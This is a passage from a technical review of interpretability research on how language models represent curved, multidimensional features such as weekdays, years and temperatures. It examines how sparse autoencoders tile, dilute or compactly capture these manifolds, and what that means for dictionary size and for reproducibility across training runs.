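Each small step in value therefore moves the vector by √(−2g′(0)) times the size of the step. Adding up the steps shows that length along the curve is proportional to distance in the concept.

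Neither hypothesis requires the curve to leave a plane, but bending it further can be useful because later layers begin by applying linear projections to activations. If z is a number between 0 and 1, a projection can recover z from an arc in a plane, but recovering z² as well requires another direction. Modell and colleagues describe a curve in p + 2 dimensions from which projections can recover every polynomial in z up to order p. A quantity that later layers use in several ways is therefore likely to have a curved representation. Bending also helps to keep neighbouring values apart, as Olah points out.

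The theory has had few tests. For the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, the order of points along the curve matched the calendar almost perfectly, with a rank correlation above 0.99. Distances along the curve did not match the number of years between points, but they did match, with a correlation of 0.99, after the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of 2019 (the year OpenAI released GPT-2) minus that year. The other two tests used an OpenAI text-embedding model, which turns a whole passage into one vector. The correlation for dates was 0.97 without any such adjustment, and the support for colours was weak. Modell and colleagues describe their approach as "manual" and say it won't scale, because someone has to propose a sensible distance for every concept. They give a good reason to expect curves in quantities that vary continuously, but three hand-picked examples don't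 show how much of a model consists of such quantities.

One later result suggests that researchers have undercounted multidimensional features. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) used the names of 29,503 real songs, films and books with their release dates, and 17,381 places in the United States with their coordinates, instead of numbers filled into a template. Earlier researchers had shown that a linear probe can read release dates and coordinates from Llama 2 7B. Modell's probe looks for every smooth function of the date that a linear projection can predict, not just the date itself. At layer 16 it found several, some of which the model represents more precisely than the date. Adding vectors that trace the resulting curve shifted the model's completions towards a chosen release year.

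As with the weekday circle, a successful linear probe doesn't show that a feature is one-dimensional. But Modell found that combinations of these functions roughly separate the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s, and a model with a separate one-dimensional feature for each decade could also produce that separation.

### The search for belief geometries

Some multidimensional features might be flat instead of curved. Suppose a model is unsure whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. A natural way to store its probabilities is as a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one possibility and the points in between stand for mixtures. With more possibilities, the triangle becomes a simplex, its higher-dimensional equivalent. Researchers had already found such shapes, called belief geometries, in small transformers trained on artificial sequences with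 known hidden states.

Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched for multidimensional features in Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, using a 16,384-latent SAE on layer 20. He grouped latents by the subspaces their decoder directions share, once into 512 clusters and once into 768, and fitted a simplex to each candidate. Thirteen clusters passed the screening. As a control, he screened random groups of latents with the same size distribution as the real clusters, and three of those also passed.

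A triangle might appear simply because different latents cover different parts of it, without the model tracking any mixture. Levinson therefore checked whether a point's full coordinates in the simplex predict the probabilities of the next token better than the best single latent does. Near the corners, 3 of the 13 clusters passed. In the interior, where a true mixture should matter most, 4 did. Five different clusters passed at least one of the two tests, and two passed both. No random group passed either. (Levinson writes in one caption that a random group passed the interior test, but his own figures show none.)

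Levinson calls it his central result that five real clusters passed and no controls did, but three controls are too few to make this strong evidence. If five of the sixteen groups passed at random, all five would be among the thirteen real clusters 29 percent of the time. The test was also harder for the controls, because a larger group offers more candidates for "best single latent". Two of the three controls had 47 and 51 latents, while no real cluster had more than 26. The difference at the screening stage, which thirteen real clusters and three controls passed, is probably better evidence that the clusters contain real structure.

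In the steering test, eight real clusters had corners meaningful enough to steer between, but only one scored higher than the best random group (0.419 against 0.358). That cluster had also passed the prediction test near the corners, and its corners seem to correspond to grammatical person. In the interior, though, its coordinates predicted worse than its best latent, which would be unexpected if the model stored mixtures there. Levinson presents these results as preliminary. From 1,280 clusters over the two runs, the search produced five candidates with some predictive support, one of which also had support from steering.

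### Why the counts don't compare

A rate computed from these searches, such as 3 circles per 500 clusters, depends on the number of clusters, which is a choice. Engels and colleagues set it to 1,000 for GPT-2. For Mistral they set a similarity threshold instead. When they varied it, a low threshold merged everything into one cluster, a high one left each latent on its own, and the weekday cluster appeared only at thresholds in between.

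A search of this kind can also find only features that pass every step. The SAE must reconstruct the feature, and the feature's latents must then end up in the same cluster. Bhalla and colleagues tested the second condition on the top three latents each for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of decoder directions failed to sort the nine latents into the right groups, while some measures of which latents are active together succeeded. This was a small test, and similarity did find the weekdays in two other models. After clustering, the researchers who ran the search scored only two-dimensional views. Finally, a person had to recognise the result. A ring of seven weekday names is easy to recognise, but a curve that tracks how formal a text is might look like a set of unrelated words. The five circles are therefore a minimum count of multidimensional features.

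Templates have the opposite bias. If 99 prompts differ only in the age they mention, all the variation in their activations, and so in the principal components, comes from age. Any model that distinguishes the ages will produce some arrangement, and the arrangement will look smooth if the activations for 40 and 41 are more alike than those for 40 and 80. The plot shows the geometry of age once a researcher has isolated it, but not how prominent age is in ordinary text or how many other concepts would look similar.

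Even the curvature needs care. Take ten temperatures, and suppose that each step up adds a new perpendicular direction of the same length, as if the model had separate yes-or-no features for "above 10 degrees", "above 20 degrees" and so on. The squared distance between two temperatures is then proportional to the number of steps between them. Apart from the scaling of the axes, the first two principal components put temperature number t at

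(cos(π(t − ½)/10), cos(2π(t − ½)/10))

Because cos 2α = 2 cos² α − 1, these points lie on a parabola. The first axis accounts for 62 percent of the variance and the second for 16 percent, so the plot shows a neat arch.

Principal component analysis can't turn a straight line of points into an arch, so the arch does reflect extra dimensions. But its second axis only separates the extremes from the middle, and nothing in the example uses that distinction. Several one-dimensional threshold features are enough to produce an arch, just as separate inputs were enough to produce Prieto and colleagues' ring of months. An arch in a plot of ages or temperatures is therefore weak evidence that a model treats the curve as a unit.

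Two-dimensional plots can also mislead by hiding a feature's other dimensions. When Modell and colleagues viewed the Mistral circles of days and months in three dimensions, they found that both rise and fall along the third.

### Concepts, variance and behaviour

"How common" could mean the share of a model's concepts that are multidimensional, the share of its activation variance that these features explain, or the share of its behaviour that depends on them. These shares could differ widely. The weekday circle is one concept among many thousands and is inactive on most text. Earlier work cited by Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2's position vectors, which encode each token's place in the text, form a helix. The helix is also a single feature, but it contributes to every token. So does a curve that represents the number of characters in a line, at least in text with fixed line widths.

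None of these studies measures what share of concepts have multidimensional representations, because none starts from a representative list of concepts. Bhalla and colleagues picked concepts that vary continuously, which are the most likely to form curves. Their results make it reasonable to assume that an ordered or cyclic quantity has a curved representation until someone shows otherwise, but they provide little evidence about names, topics, languages or whether a bracket is open. For a fairer estimate, researchers could draw concepts at random, perhaps from the labels of an SAE's latents, fix the prompts in advance, and then check on new prompts whether a curve fits better than a single direction.

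The variance figures, such as the 90 percent that Bhalla and colleagues kept for steering, cover only prompts about a concept that someone had already chosen. An estimate for ordinary text would be more useful, and it would not be especially hard to get for known features. Researchers could add up what the weekday, month and year clusters contribute to the reconstruction over a large body of text, though the total would leave out any features that nobody has found.

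The only direct measurement is of how much models' behaviour depends on multidimensional features, and it covers very little of that behaviour. In weekday and month arithmetic, the circle carries nearly all of the information about the starting day or month that early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B pass on. Engels and colleagues chose these tasks because earlier work on small networks had found circles in tasks of that form. Steering along curves also changes what Llama models write about ages, temperatures, colours and release years, but this shows only that the curves can influence the output, not how much the models normally depend on them. These experiments don't show what fraction of everything else a model does depends on curved features.

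## How a standard autoencoder represents a curved feature

If a model stores an ordered quantity on a curve, an SAE has to rebuild that curve from rays. It can do this in several ways, and a circle is enough to show how they differ. Our example is the weekday circle at fixed intensity, with radius 1 and the gaps between the days filled in so that every angle is equally common.

### A circle built from rays

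Place n latents at equal distances around the circle, each with a decoder direction of length 1, so that neighbours are an angle Δ = 2π/n apart. A point that lies φ past one latent lies Δ − φ before the next. The SAE can rebuild it exactly from those two latents, with strengths

sin(Δ − φ)/sin Δ and sin φ/sin Δ

With four latents, pointing right, up, left and down, the strengths are the sizes of the point's coordinates. For Tuesday, at (0.62, 0.78), "right" has strength 0.62, "up" has strength 0.78, and the other two latents stay at zero.

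The sparsity penalty charges for the sum of the strengths, known as the L1 cost. Here the sum simplifies to cos(φ − Δ/2)/cos(Δ/2), which is 1 for a point in line with a latent and highest halfway between two latents. Averaging over φ gives

mean L1 cost = tan(π/n)/(π/n)

If only one latent may be active, the best choice is the nearest one. For a point at an angle ψ from that latent, the best strength is cos ψ, which leaves an error of length sin ψ. Since ψ varies evenly between −π/n and π/n,

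mean squared error = ½ − ½ · sin(2π/n)/(2π/n)

| Latents | Arc on which each is active (two active) | Mean L1 cost (two active) | Mean squared error (one active) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 180° | 1.273 | 0.182 |
| 8 | 90° | 1.055 | 0.050 |
| 24 | 30° | 1.006 | 0.006 |

With two latents active, all three dictionaries reconstruct the circle perfectly, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The penalty is lower with more latents, each covering a shorter arc, an arrangement called tiling. It can't fall below 1, because the length of a sum of vectors never exceeds the sum of their lengths. Going from four latents to eight achieves 80 percent of the possible reduction. With one latent active, extra latents also make the reconstruction more accurate.

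### What the sparsity penalty rewards

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, makes the same point about data in general. As with the single latent for "red square", one latent pointing directly at a data point incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than two that add up to it. An SAE with unlimited latents would therefore do best with one for every ray from the offset b that contains data. Seven exact weekdays at fixed intensity need seven latents, but a continuous circle would need infinitely many.

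Dorrell also works out that, under the loss given earlier, an extra latent stops helping once no reconstruction error is longer than λ/2. On the circle, the penalty makes every reconstruction fall slightly short. With n latents, the error is λ/2 for a point in line with a latent and (λ/2)/cos(π/n), which is always slightly larger, for a point halfway between two latents. So another latent always lowers the loss, though with 24 latents the larger error already exceeds λ/2 by less than 1 percent. In practice the dictionary has a fixed size, so a latent that refines the circle is not available for some rarer feature.

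Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a related result for features whose values fill a whole sphere in d dimensions. Suppose the dictionary already contains d perpendicular directions that span the feature. Provided the penalty is small enough, adding any other direction from the same subspace still lowers the expected loss. (They allow negative strengths, so two of their directions do the work of the four latents above.)

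On the circle, the penalty makes the reconstruction fall short by the same amount, δ, in each active coordinate. For a point near the diagonal, the two shortfalls combine into an error of length √2 δ along the diagonal. Adding a latent lowers the loss wherever the shortfall in its direction exceeds δ, so adding a diagonal latent lowers it. Dalili and Mahdavi also show that a dictionary made of the perpendicular directions and their duplicates isn't stable, because turning one duplicate slightly towards the diagonal lowers the loss.

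Both papers assume that the SAE finds the best possible strengths for every input, which a real encoder may not do. Dalili and Mahdavi's result also applies only to SAEs with an L1 penalty, which excludes TopK SAEs, since these limit the number of active latents by keeping only the k strongest for each token.

### When too few latents may be active

A cap on active latents can force tiling in another way. Suppose a feature occupies d dimensions, its values have length t, and at most k latents may be active on it, with k less than d. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that keeping every error below ε then takes at least

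C · (t/ε)^((d − k)/k)

latents, where C doesn't depend on ε. The number therefore grows without bound as the allowed error shrinks. For a circle with one active latent, the exponent is 1. The worst error is sin(π/n), so an error of 0.01 takes 315 latents and an error of 0.001 takes 3,142. Once two latents may be active, four are enough for no error at all.

In higher dimensions, the bound grows much faster as the allowed error shrinks. For a six-dimensional feature with one active latent, the exponent is 5, so halving the allowed error multiplies the bound by 32. But the theorem assumes that the feature takes every value in some patch of the sphere in its subspace. An arc of a circle meets this condition, but a curve that winds through six dimensions doesn't, because it leaves nearly all of any such patch empty. With one active latent, the number of latents such a curve needs grows only like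 1/ε. The documented features for days, years and ages are mostly curves, so the theorem doesn't show that they need exponentially many latents.

The cap on active latents in a real SAE also applies to all features together. An SAE that allows 64 active latents can use two for the weekday and 62 for everything else. Dalili and Mahdavi tested this with artificial activations in 768 dimensions, each the sum of four features drawn from a set of 256, plus a little noise. The features had between 1 and 16 dimensions. They trained TopK SAEs with 4,096 latents and counted how many latents supplied 90 percent of the reconstruction within each feature's subspace.

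| Dimensions of the feature | 1 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latents per feature, 64 active | 2.0 | 8.1 | 17.9 | 25.9 | 31.8 |
| Latents per feature, 32 active | 2.0 | 8.0 | 15.0 | 22.7 | 646.8 |
| Variance explained, 64 active | 99.5% | 98.1% | 96.6% | 94.6% | 92.6% |
| Variance explained, 32 active | 99.6% | 98.5% | 96.7% | 94.3% | 47.1% |

With 64 active latents, a trained TopK SAE used about 2d latents for a feature of d dimensions. This matches one pair of opposite latents per dimension, as in the four-latent circle, so training can apparently find a compact code. With 32 active latents, the count for the largest features jumped to 647. However, the SAE explained less than half of the variance in those features, so the 647 latents do not form a fine and accurate tiling, and many may mainly represent something else.

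A high cap on active latents doesn't guarantee a compact code either. Dalili and Mahdavi also trained SAEs with 256 latents, four of them active at a time, on a noisy circle, sphere and helix. Two active latents are enough for a circle and three for the other shapes, but the latents still specialised in short stretches. The dictionary has far more latents than such simple shapes require, and training has to assign the extra ones to some part of the data.

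### Compact capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues sort the possible codes into three regimes. In compact capture, a fixed group of latents reconstructs every point on the manifold to within a set tolerance. The group is no larger than the feature's embedding dimension, and all its latents are active at every point. The other two regimes are forms of tiling. In shattering, the sets of latents active at different points hardly overlap. In dilution, these sets overlap considerably, but no group as small as the embedding dimension can reconstruct the whole manifold.

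Strict compact capture of a circle needs two latents that are both active at every angle. If the SAE sets its offset b to (−1, −1), the strengths 1 + cos θ and 1 + sin θ are never negative and rebuild the circle exactly, with a mean sparsity penalty of 2. But the offset is the same for every input, so on text that doesn't mention a weekday, both latents would have to stay at strength 1 to cancel it.

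Without that shift, two latents can't represent the circle. The circle's points average to zero, so the strengths of two independent directions would also have to average to zero. Non-negative strengths can do that only if they are always zero. By the same argument, a shape of embedding dimension k centred on the offset needs at least k + 1 non-negative latents. Bhalla and colleagues' theorem on compact capture avoids this limit by allowing negative strengths.

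A ring displaced along a third direction, like the cone of weekdays in GPT-2, is easier to capture compactly, because three latents can be active together almost everywhere on it. But the L1 penalty still favors a fine tiling. If the displacement equals the ring's radius, the penalty is 1.58 times the length of the vector with three latents, and close to 1 times the length with a fine tiling.

With 24 latents and one active at a time, the circle is shattered. For an example of dilution, keep the 24 latents but let each be active on half of the circle, with strength

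zᵢ = max(0, dᵢ · x)/6

Twelve latents are then active at almost every point, six times as many as necessary, and each contributes only a small part of the reconstruction. The reconstruction is exact, and the mean L1 penalty is 1.27, the same as with four latents.

The L1 penalty alone would not lead to this diluted code, because tiling with two active latents has a penalty of only 1.006. The encoder may partly explain why such codes appear. A standard encoder can compute the diluted strengths exactly, but with more than four latents it can't compute the tiled ones exactly. Each tiled strength has a sharp peak at the latent's own direction, whereas a weighted sum followed by a ReLU has a rounded one. The encoder can still come close if each of the 24 latents is active within 30 degrees of its direction, so that about four are active at once. The mean squared error is then below 0.001 and the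 penalty is about 1.03.

The theorem gives conditions under which compact capture works for a manifold in a k-dimensional subspace:

- The dictionary contains k latents whose directions span exactly that subspace.
- Any two directions in the dictionary have a cosine similarity, ignoring sign, of less than 1/(2k − 1).
- The SAE reconstructs the manifold to within some tolerance.

An idealised procedure then captures the manifold with an error of at most a constant times that tolerance. It picks latents one at a time, each time choosing the best match for what is still unexplained. The similarity condition ensures that no other combination of latents can be mistaken for the right group. For a circle, the similarity limit is 1/3, so any two directions must be at least 70.5 degrees apart. Tiling with eight or 24 latents breaks this condition, and so do the four latents in opposite pairs.

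Real dictionaries can violate this condition too. In the SAE that Engels and colleagues trained on Mistral 7B, Dalili and Mahdavi found clusters of latents linked by cosine similarities of 0.5 or more. The largest similarity among 32,768 random directions in 4,096 dimensions would be only about 0.1, so lack of space doesn't explain these clusters. The theorem describes what a good dictionary would make possible, but it doesn't show that training produces one, and the results on the L1 penalty give a reason to doubt that it does.

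### A test with known manifolds

To see which regime training produces, Bhalla and colleagues built artificial data from 48 manifolds, six each of eight types: circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat disks and line segments. They centred each manifold, scaled it to the same average size and placed it in a random subspace of a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of one point from each of four randomly chosen manifolds, with almost no noise. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents on two million of these points, allowing between 3 and 25 latents to be active.

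Their main measure, restricted R², tests directly for compact capture. For one manifold, they choose the few decoder directions that best explain its true contribution to the data. They keep the strengths the SAE gave those latents, set all other latents to zero, and measure how much of the manifold's variance the decoder recovers. The capture would be compact if the value were near 1 when the number of chosen latents equals the embedding dimension.

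The score peaked when about four latents could be active and fell with either fewer or more. According to Bhalla and colleagues, the autoencoder passes through all three regimes as this cap on active latents rises. With a low cap, manifolds break up across unrelated groups of latents. With an intermediate cap, compact groups span each manifold. With a high cap, many redundant latents are active at each point. They also tracked this change by counting the latents active on each manifold and measuring how widely each latent's active points were spread.

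The peak's location is odd, however, because four active latents allow only one for each of the four manifolds, while the average manifold needs 2.6 dimensions. If only one latent at a time may be active on a circle, a group of two recovers at most half of the circle's variance. So most of these shapes can't be almost fully captured at the peak. Another measure, how cleanly the latents sort into one group per manifold, was best with about 8 to 16 active latents. That fits better, since four manifolds need ten or eleven dimensions on average.

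The test is also easier than a language model in one respect, because its 48 manifolds need 126 dimensions in total and so fit into 128 without superposition as Bhalla and colleagues define it, though their random subspaces overlap. The test is still good evidence that the same type of SAE, trained on the same data, can organise a manifold quite differently depending on the cap.

### Llama 3.1 8B

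For the test on a real model, Bhalla and colleagues trained SAEs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B, using 500 million tokens from The Pile, a large collection of text. The SAEs had 32,768 or 65,536 latents and were of five types. Besides standard SAEs, which use the L1 penalty, and TopK SAEs, the researchers tested three others:

- JumpReLU SAEs give each latent a learned threshold and set it to zero below that.
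- BatchTopK SAEs fix the average number of active latents over a batch, so some tokens can use more than others.
- Matryoshka SAEs arrange their latents in nested sets and train the smaller sets to reconstruct the activation by themselves.

The capped SAEs allowed 64, 128 or 256 active latents. The analysis included only the 16 of 25 listed SAEs that explained more than 85 percent of the variance in held-out activations.

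They then applied the restricted R² test to the manifolds they had found with templates, such as days, years, colours and temperatures. Averaged over manifolds and SAEs, the variance recovered rose as they allowed more latents, and levelled off only when the number of latents was well above the embedding dimension. They conclude that current SAEs are in the dilution regime. Some of the excess arises because latent strengths can't be negative, so even covering each dimension with a pair of opposite latents takes twice as many latents as dimensions. This probably doesn't explain all of the excess, since Bhalla and colleagues say diluted groups often have about ten times as many latents as the embedding dimension.

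The representation of months in Mistral 7B looks similar. Dalili and Mahdavi selected 77 latents, in the SAE from Engels and colleagues, that respond to month names but rarely to other text. In a plot of the ring, 12 of these latents appear to tile it, each dominating its own stretch, but they supply only 28 percent of the 77 latents' total activity on month names. Looking only at the strongest latent at each point would therefore miss most of the representation.

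Bhalla and colleagues also plotted tuning curves, a tool from neuroscience that shows how strongly a neuron responds to each value of a stimulus. A neuron in the visual cortex, for example, may respond most to edges at one angle and less to edges at nearby angles. For the ten most important latents in each SAE, they plotted activity against the year in prompts of the form "The date is [year]". The curves were smooth and overlapping, and each latent responded to only some years.

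In most of the SAEs, some latents tracked the last digit of the year and were active once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. A latent that responds to 1967, 1977 and 1987 doesn't cover a single stretch of the timeline, so this pattern differs somewhat from what tiling suggests. It may be a sensible arrangement, because 30 latents, ten for the last digit and one for each of 20 decades, can identify 200 years. The wording of the prompts may also contribute. Llama 3 models split numbers into blocks of up to three digits, so the last token of a four-digit year is its final digit alone, and a latent active there might partly be responding to that token.

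For the days of the week, the researchers sampled points throughout the three-dimensional space around the circle and recorded the most active latent at each one. The space divided into regions for individual days. TopK SAEs produced wedges around the centre, while standard SAEs produced regions with straight edges. The boundaries between latents therefore depend partly on the SAE's design, even when the circle itself is present in the model's representations.

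In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a less technical account of the same research, one latent responds at one end of the temperature curve and is labeled "Cold weather and its effects". Another responds at the opposite end and has a label about extreme heat. Both labels are reasonable, but they give someone reading the dictionary no sign that the two latents belong to the same curve.

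### How much information dilution loses

Dilution describes how widely an SAE spreads a manifold over its latents. An SAE can dilute a manifold without losing any of it, as with the diluted circle, which all 24 latents together rebuild exactly. Restricted R² can still be low. If a researcher keeps only the four latents that point right, up, left and down, each contributes a sixth of what a complete four-latent code would need, so the reconstruction is a circle of radius 1/6 and restricted R² is 0.31. Multiplying those four strengths by six would rebuild the original circle perfectly, so even these four latents contain all the information.

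The number of latents at which the Llama curve levels off therefore measures dilution. The curve's final height is better evidence about loss, because any variance still unexplained with all the latents in use is missing from the reconstruction. An average over ordinary text can't replace this evidence, because it can hide the loss of a rare feature. In Dalili and Mahdavi's tests, a BatchTopK SAE's reconstructions preserved 99.7 percent of GPT-2 small's predictive performance, on a scale where zero means deleting the activations, but even that average could hide such a loss.

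Another of their tests measures more directly how information about a feature is spread across latents. They took ten families of words, including weekdays, months, colours and countries, and chose latents that detect each family. They then used a simple classifier to identify which member of the family was present from those latents. With up to six latents per family from the BatchTopK SAE, the classifier was right 68.9 percent of the time, and with up to 24 it was right 86.7 percent of the time. Much of the information missing from the smaller group was therefore in other latents in the dictionary.

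Even these figures probably understate what the SAE retains. The selection rule required each latent to be active on at least half of a family's examples, which excludes a latent that responds only to Tuesday. If the SAE represented the weekdays with seven latents, one for each day, the rule would exclude all seven even if they identified every day without error. Researchers could measure the lost information more directly by training one model to predict the year from all the latents and another to predict it from the raw activation vector, then comparing their errors on new prompts.

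## What curved features cost in dictionary size and reproducibility

When an SAE tiles a curved feature finely, it uses latents that could have represented rarer features, so the dictionary may leave those features out. A circle can also be tiled in many equally good ways, so two SAEs trained on the same data may learn different latents for it, and a group of latents found in one may not exist in the other.

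### Dividing latents among features

Michaud and colleagues treat SAE training as the problem of dividing N latents among the model's features. They adapt a model from Brill (2024), in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution*, which describes how neural networks divide their capacity among parts of their data. They assume that each latent is active for only one feature, that its decoder direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are perpendicular. The loss on an activation vector is then the sum of the losses on its active features. If feature i is active on a share pᵢ of inputs, and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the average loss on it when it has nᵢ latents, the best dictionary minimises

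p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …, where n₁ + n₂ + n₃ + … = N

Each new latent should go wherever it lowers this sum most. If every feature is one-dimensional and has a fixed intensity, one latent is enough for each. An SAE with N latents then covers the N most common features, and doubling the dictionary doubles the number of features found. If the frequency of the feature ranked i is proportional to i^−(1+α), the features left out have a combined frequency proportional to N^−α, and the loss falls at that rate.

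A manifold, however, can keep absorbing latents. If its loss falls as n^−β, the nth latent lowers that loss by about βn^−(1+β), while covering the nth most common one-dimensional feature lowers the loss in proportion to n^−(1+α). The gain with the smaller exponent shrinks more slowly as n grows, so almost every new latent eventually lowers the loss more on the manifold when β is less than α, and on a new feature when β is greater than α.

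The same comparison decides the outcome if every feature is a manifold with the same β. In the best allocation, one more latent is worth the same everywhere, so pᵢnᵢ^−(1+β) is equal for all features that have latents. This gives

nᵢ ∝ i^−γ, with γ = (1 + α)/(1 + β)

When β is less than α, γ is greater than 1 and the sum of i^−γ over all ranks is finite. The most common features then keep a fixed share of the latents as the dictionary grows. The number of features found grows only as N^(1/γ), so the number found per latent falls towards zero. When β is greater than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to N. The total loss falls as N^−β in the first case and as N^−α in the second. Both are smooth power laws, so a steady fall in loss isn't evidence that larger SAEs are finding new features at a good rate.

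For a numerical example, let the most common feature be a manifold with loss n^−β and all the others be one-dimensional. Their relative frequencies are i^−1.5, so α = 0.5, and one latent removes the whole loss on a one-dimensional feature. The first latent goes to the manifold. With β = 0.1, a second latent there would lower the loss by 1 − 2^−0.1, or 0.067. Covering the sixth most common feature lowers it by 0.068 and covering the seventh by 0.054, so the next five latents go to new features and the one after that goes to the manifold. Continuing in this way gives the following allocations:

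| Latents in the dictionary | On the manifold, β = 0.1 | Other features found, β = 0.1 | On the manifold, β = 1 | Other features found, β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 63 | 26 | 74 |
| 10,000 | 6,950 | 3,050 | 930 | 9,070 |
| 1 million | 893,000 | 107,000 | 31,000 | 969,000 |
| 100 million | 96.7 million | 3.3 million | 1.0 million | 99.0 million |

Michaud and colleagues ran a similar simulation, also with α = 0.5. When β was far below α, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

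### Measurements on toy manifolds and real dictionaries

To estimate β, Michaud and colleagues trained SAEs on one synthetic manifold at a time. On a circle, the loss levelled off after dozens of latents. Hollow spheres in six to eight dimensions could absorb at least 10,000 latents, with β at about 0.05. At that rate, increasing the latents from 100 to 10,000 lowers the loss by only a fifth, but these slow, steady gains allow a common manifold to absorb most of a large dictionary.

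When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, the loss instead levelled off at about 2d latents for a feature of d dimensions, probably because the dictionary used one pair of opposite latents per dimension. Michaud and colleagues consider this result the strongest argument that manifolds don't cause bad scaling, because real features vary in intensity, as the cone of weekdays in GPT-2 does.

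This argument may depend on the type of SAE. Narrow tiles would still have a lower sparsity penalty at every intensity, but a ReLU encoder has trouble computing them. A ReLU latent needs a negative offset to respond only to a narrow arc, and because the offset is fixed, the arc widens as the vector gets longer. JumpReLU SAEs have the same problem because their thresholds are fixed, and Michaud and colleagues found the same early plateau with them. A TopK SAE keeps the latents that respond most strongly, and these need not change as the vector gets longer. It could therefore tile a cone as finely as a circle, but Michaud and colleagues didn't test TopK SAEs.

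To estimate α, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a collection of open SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models, by how often they fire. Between ranks 100 and 10,000, firing frequency fell as a power of rank, with an exponent of −0.74 in one SAE and −0.57 in the other. Michaud and colleagues say this would imply an α of about 0.5 to 0.7 if latents matched features one to one. But the exponent in their model is −(1 + α), so the same measurements would give an α of about −0.26 and −0.43. Frequencies can't keep falling that slowly through an unlimited list of features, because their sum is the average number of features active at once, which must be finite. We can therefore learn little from this measurement about the rare features that matter here. A second estimate, which they call highly speculative, uses the scaling laws of language models and gives an α of 0.07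 to 0.34.

They also looked for signs of tiling in the decoder directions of Gemma Scope SAEs. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents whose cosine similarity with their nearest neighbour was above 0.97. In the one SAE they examined further, all of these neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired in over 250 million tokens. Latents around a circle are that similar only if there are at least 26 of them, so these SAEs probably contain few finely tiled circles. The test is weaker for features with more dimensions, since 10,000 latents spread evenly over a sphere in eight dimensions would all have a cosine similarity below 0.95 with their nearest neighbour.

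Michaud and colleagues say they "do not resolve" whether current SAEs are in the bad regime, because they know neither the true feature frequencies nor the shapes of real manifolds. The known examples suggest a more moderate effect on dictionary size. Most are curves, and the loss on the toy circle levelled off early. The months in Mistral 7B involve 77 of 65,536 latents, or 0.12 percent, so a hundred features like that would use about 12 percent of the dictionary. That is a large share, but it would fall as the dictionary grows if each feature needs only a fixed number of latents. The bad regime would require common features that can use thousands of latents, and no one has yet confirmed such a feature in a language model.

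### Different latents from the same data

SAE training starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on an MLP of Pythia 160M, a small open model. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired the latents of one SAE with those of the other to maximize total similarity, once for encoder directions and once for decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

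Only 42 percent of the latents were shared between runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 percent. Even among nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the latents in any one had no counterpart in the other eight. Some of these unmatched latents had accurate explanations, so a single SAE probably misses many interpretable latents that another run would find.

Bhalla and colleagues suggest that manifolds could cause this instability. Rotating all the tiles on an evenly filled circle gives a different dictionary with the same loss, and a subspace also has many equally good sets of axes. Training runs with different seeds may therefore produce different but equally valid descriptions of the same feature.

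Differences in how SAEs place latents around circles, such as the weekday circle, can't account for many of the unmatched latents, though, because the matching threshold of 0.7 similarity allows an angle of up to 45.6 degrees. If two SAEs each cover a circle with the same number of evenly spaced decoder directions, four or more, every latent in one is within 45 degrees of a latent in the other, however the two sets are rotated. Now suppose each SAE covers a subspace with one pair of opposite latents per dimension, in a random orientation. A latent always has a match in two dimensions, but only about 90 percent of the time in three and 29 percent of the time in eight. Arbitrary choices of axes in larger subspaces could therefore account for many of the unmatched latents.

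### A region that recurs

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, measured how often each latent reappears across training runs. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and again changed only the starting weights. They call a latent stable if at least 95 percent of the other SAEs contain a decoder direction with a similarity of 0.7 or more, and unstable if at most 5 percent do. About 52 percent of the latents were stable and 10 percent unstable. Removing unstable latents damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable latents.

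The decoder directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in a lower-dimensional region. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors fills, was 59 to 65 percent of GPT-2's 768 dimensions, compared with about 80 percent for stable latents. The main directions of this region in one SAE accurately described the unstable latents of another. Gerasimov and colleagues conclude that seed dependence often reflects different choices of axes within a shared region.

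They tested this mechanism on artificial data in 32 dimensions with 100 features, 80 pointing in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Latents for the 80 reappeared almost every time, while latents for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Since all 100 features are one-dimensional, a recurring subspace doesn't show that a model has multidimensional features. A quarter is also surprisingly low, because if each SAE had four or more latents spread evenly around the plane, nearly all of them would have matches. The learned latents therefore probably include directions from outside the plane.

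The shared region in GPT-2 is also very large for this purpose, at roughly 450 to 500 dimensions. A random 480-dimensional subspace would already capture about 62 percent of the variance of any set of directions. The recurrence is evidence of common structure, but it concerns about 1,600 latents pooled together, not the subspace of any particular feature. Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't prove that every unstable latent comes from arbitrary axes.

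*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) describes a linear autoencoder without sparsity, in which all the best solutions use the same subspace and the training procedure determines the directions within it. SAEs have less freedom, because an exact symmetry can only reorder or rescale their latents. According to the paper, an approximate version of the linear autoencoder's freedom should remain within groups of latents that are active together.

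### Rarity, training and the type of SAE

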